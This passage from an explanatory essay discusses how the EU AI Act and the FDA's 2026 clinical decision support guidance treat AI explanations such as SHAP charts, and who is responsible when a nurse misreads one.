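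The duty on AI literacy has become weaker. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but lawmakers came to see this as too great a burden, particularly for small companies. Organisations must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a general course on AI, even if staff still could not read the deterioration chart afterwards. Article 26 will set a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, because the people who oversee them must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

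These duties will not apply to many systems until later than the table suggests. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Medical devices remain within the high-risk rules, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, but the Commission can limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to these devices if the EU's medical device laws already protect people equally well.

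Article 86 of the Act, as published on the data-protection website RGPD, also gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision affects the person significantly and is based on the output of an Annex III system. A refused borrower could therefore use it, but a patient whose doctor used an AI medical device generally could not.

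It is unclear whether the borrower can use this right yet. The amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which applies to Article 86, but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. AlgoSoc, a research programme, has published an argument that the right may have little practical effect anyway, because it covers few systems and overlaps with an existing right in EU data protection law.

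*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. As in the example of the paid-off debt, a readable list of the facts the bank used may be enough for this.

### What the FDA requires

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains which software falls outside the rules for medical devices. The software must meet four criteria:

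1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals.
4. It is intended to let them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, however good its heat maps are. A model that uses ordinary blood test results might meet all four. For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is known and unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review. A warning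 about a damaged potassium sample would fit that description.

A SHAP chart supplies little of this information. Much of what the FDA recommends is closer to the evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to rely on. The agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates, according to another National Law Review article. Software that requires a nurse to respond within minutes is therefore less likely to qualify.

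Of all these rules, the fourth criterion depends most on users being able to understand an explanation and use it to catch errors. The EU requires human oversight in addition to accuracy and risk management, whereas in the United States software can fall outside the device rules partly because clinicians can independently review its recommendations. If they can't really do so, patients lose the protection of those rules and get little in return.

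The criterion is about what the software is intended to do, and a chart can mislead despite its intended purpose. Doctors can review a short checklist like the Centor score by adding up the points themselves, but they can't do that with a model made of 300 decision trees. A SHAP chart shows which inputs counted, but not whether the recommendation makes medical sense. The University of Michigan says regulators have "pinned their hopes" on clinicians spotting flaws in explanations, which the clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment mostly failed to do. Software outside the device rules may also reach doctors without evidence that users interpret it correctly, which the FDA required for the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

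### Who is responsible for a misreading

A nurse can misread a chart even when every score on it is correct. Suppose a hospital's chart compares each patient with others in intensive care, as in the second worked example, and the bar for a patient's low blood pressure points left. The nurse thinks this means the low pressure is protecting the patient and waits, and the patient gets worse.

One answer is that the nurse is responsible for the misreading, because professionals answer for their decisions. Defenders of explanations often start from the same idea, arguing that people who must answer for a decision deserve to see reasons, and that showing them only a number treats them as order-takers. This is a good argument for giving the nurse information, but the nurse is responsible for the misreading only if the nurse could have avoided it. If the screen didn't name the reference group, even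 a careful reader could have made the same mistake.

The AI Act spreads the duties more widely. The supplier must make the output interpretable and describe risks that could arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Lawyers could dispute whether an honest misreading counts as misuse, but the comprehension tests have shown that such misreadings are foreseeable. The hospital must provide trained staff and support them. If the screen stated the comparison clearly, and the nurse had learned what it meant and had time to read it, most of the responsibility would shift to the nurse.

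The supplier should usually bear the largest share of responsibility, because it can prevent the mistake most easily. One line on the screen would reach every hospital that uses the software, while each hospital can train only its own staff. A note in the manual wouldn't be enough. In the cancer-risk experiment, most people who had just read the correct description of the percentages failed to pick it out, so suppliers need to test whether users understand the wording.

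Regulators enforce these duties, but each country's liability law determines whether an injured patient can get compensation and who would have to pay it. Investigators would also need to know what the nurse saw. Some SHAP charts change when the software runs again, so the hospital should keep a copy of each chart it displays, along with the reference group and settings.
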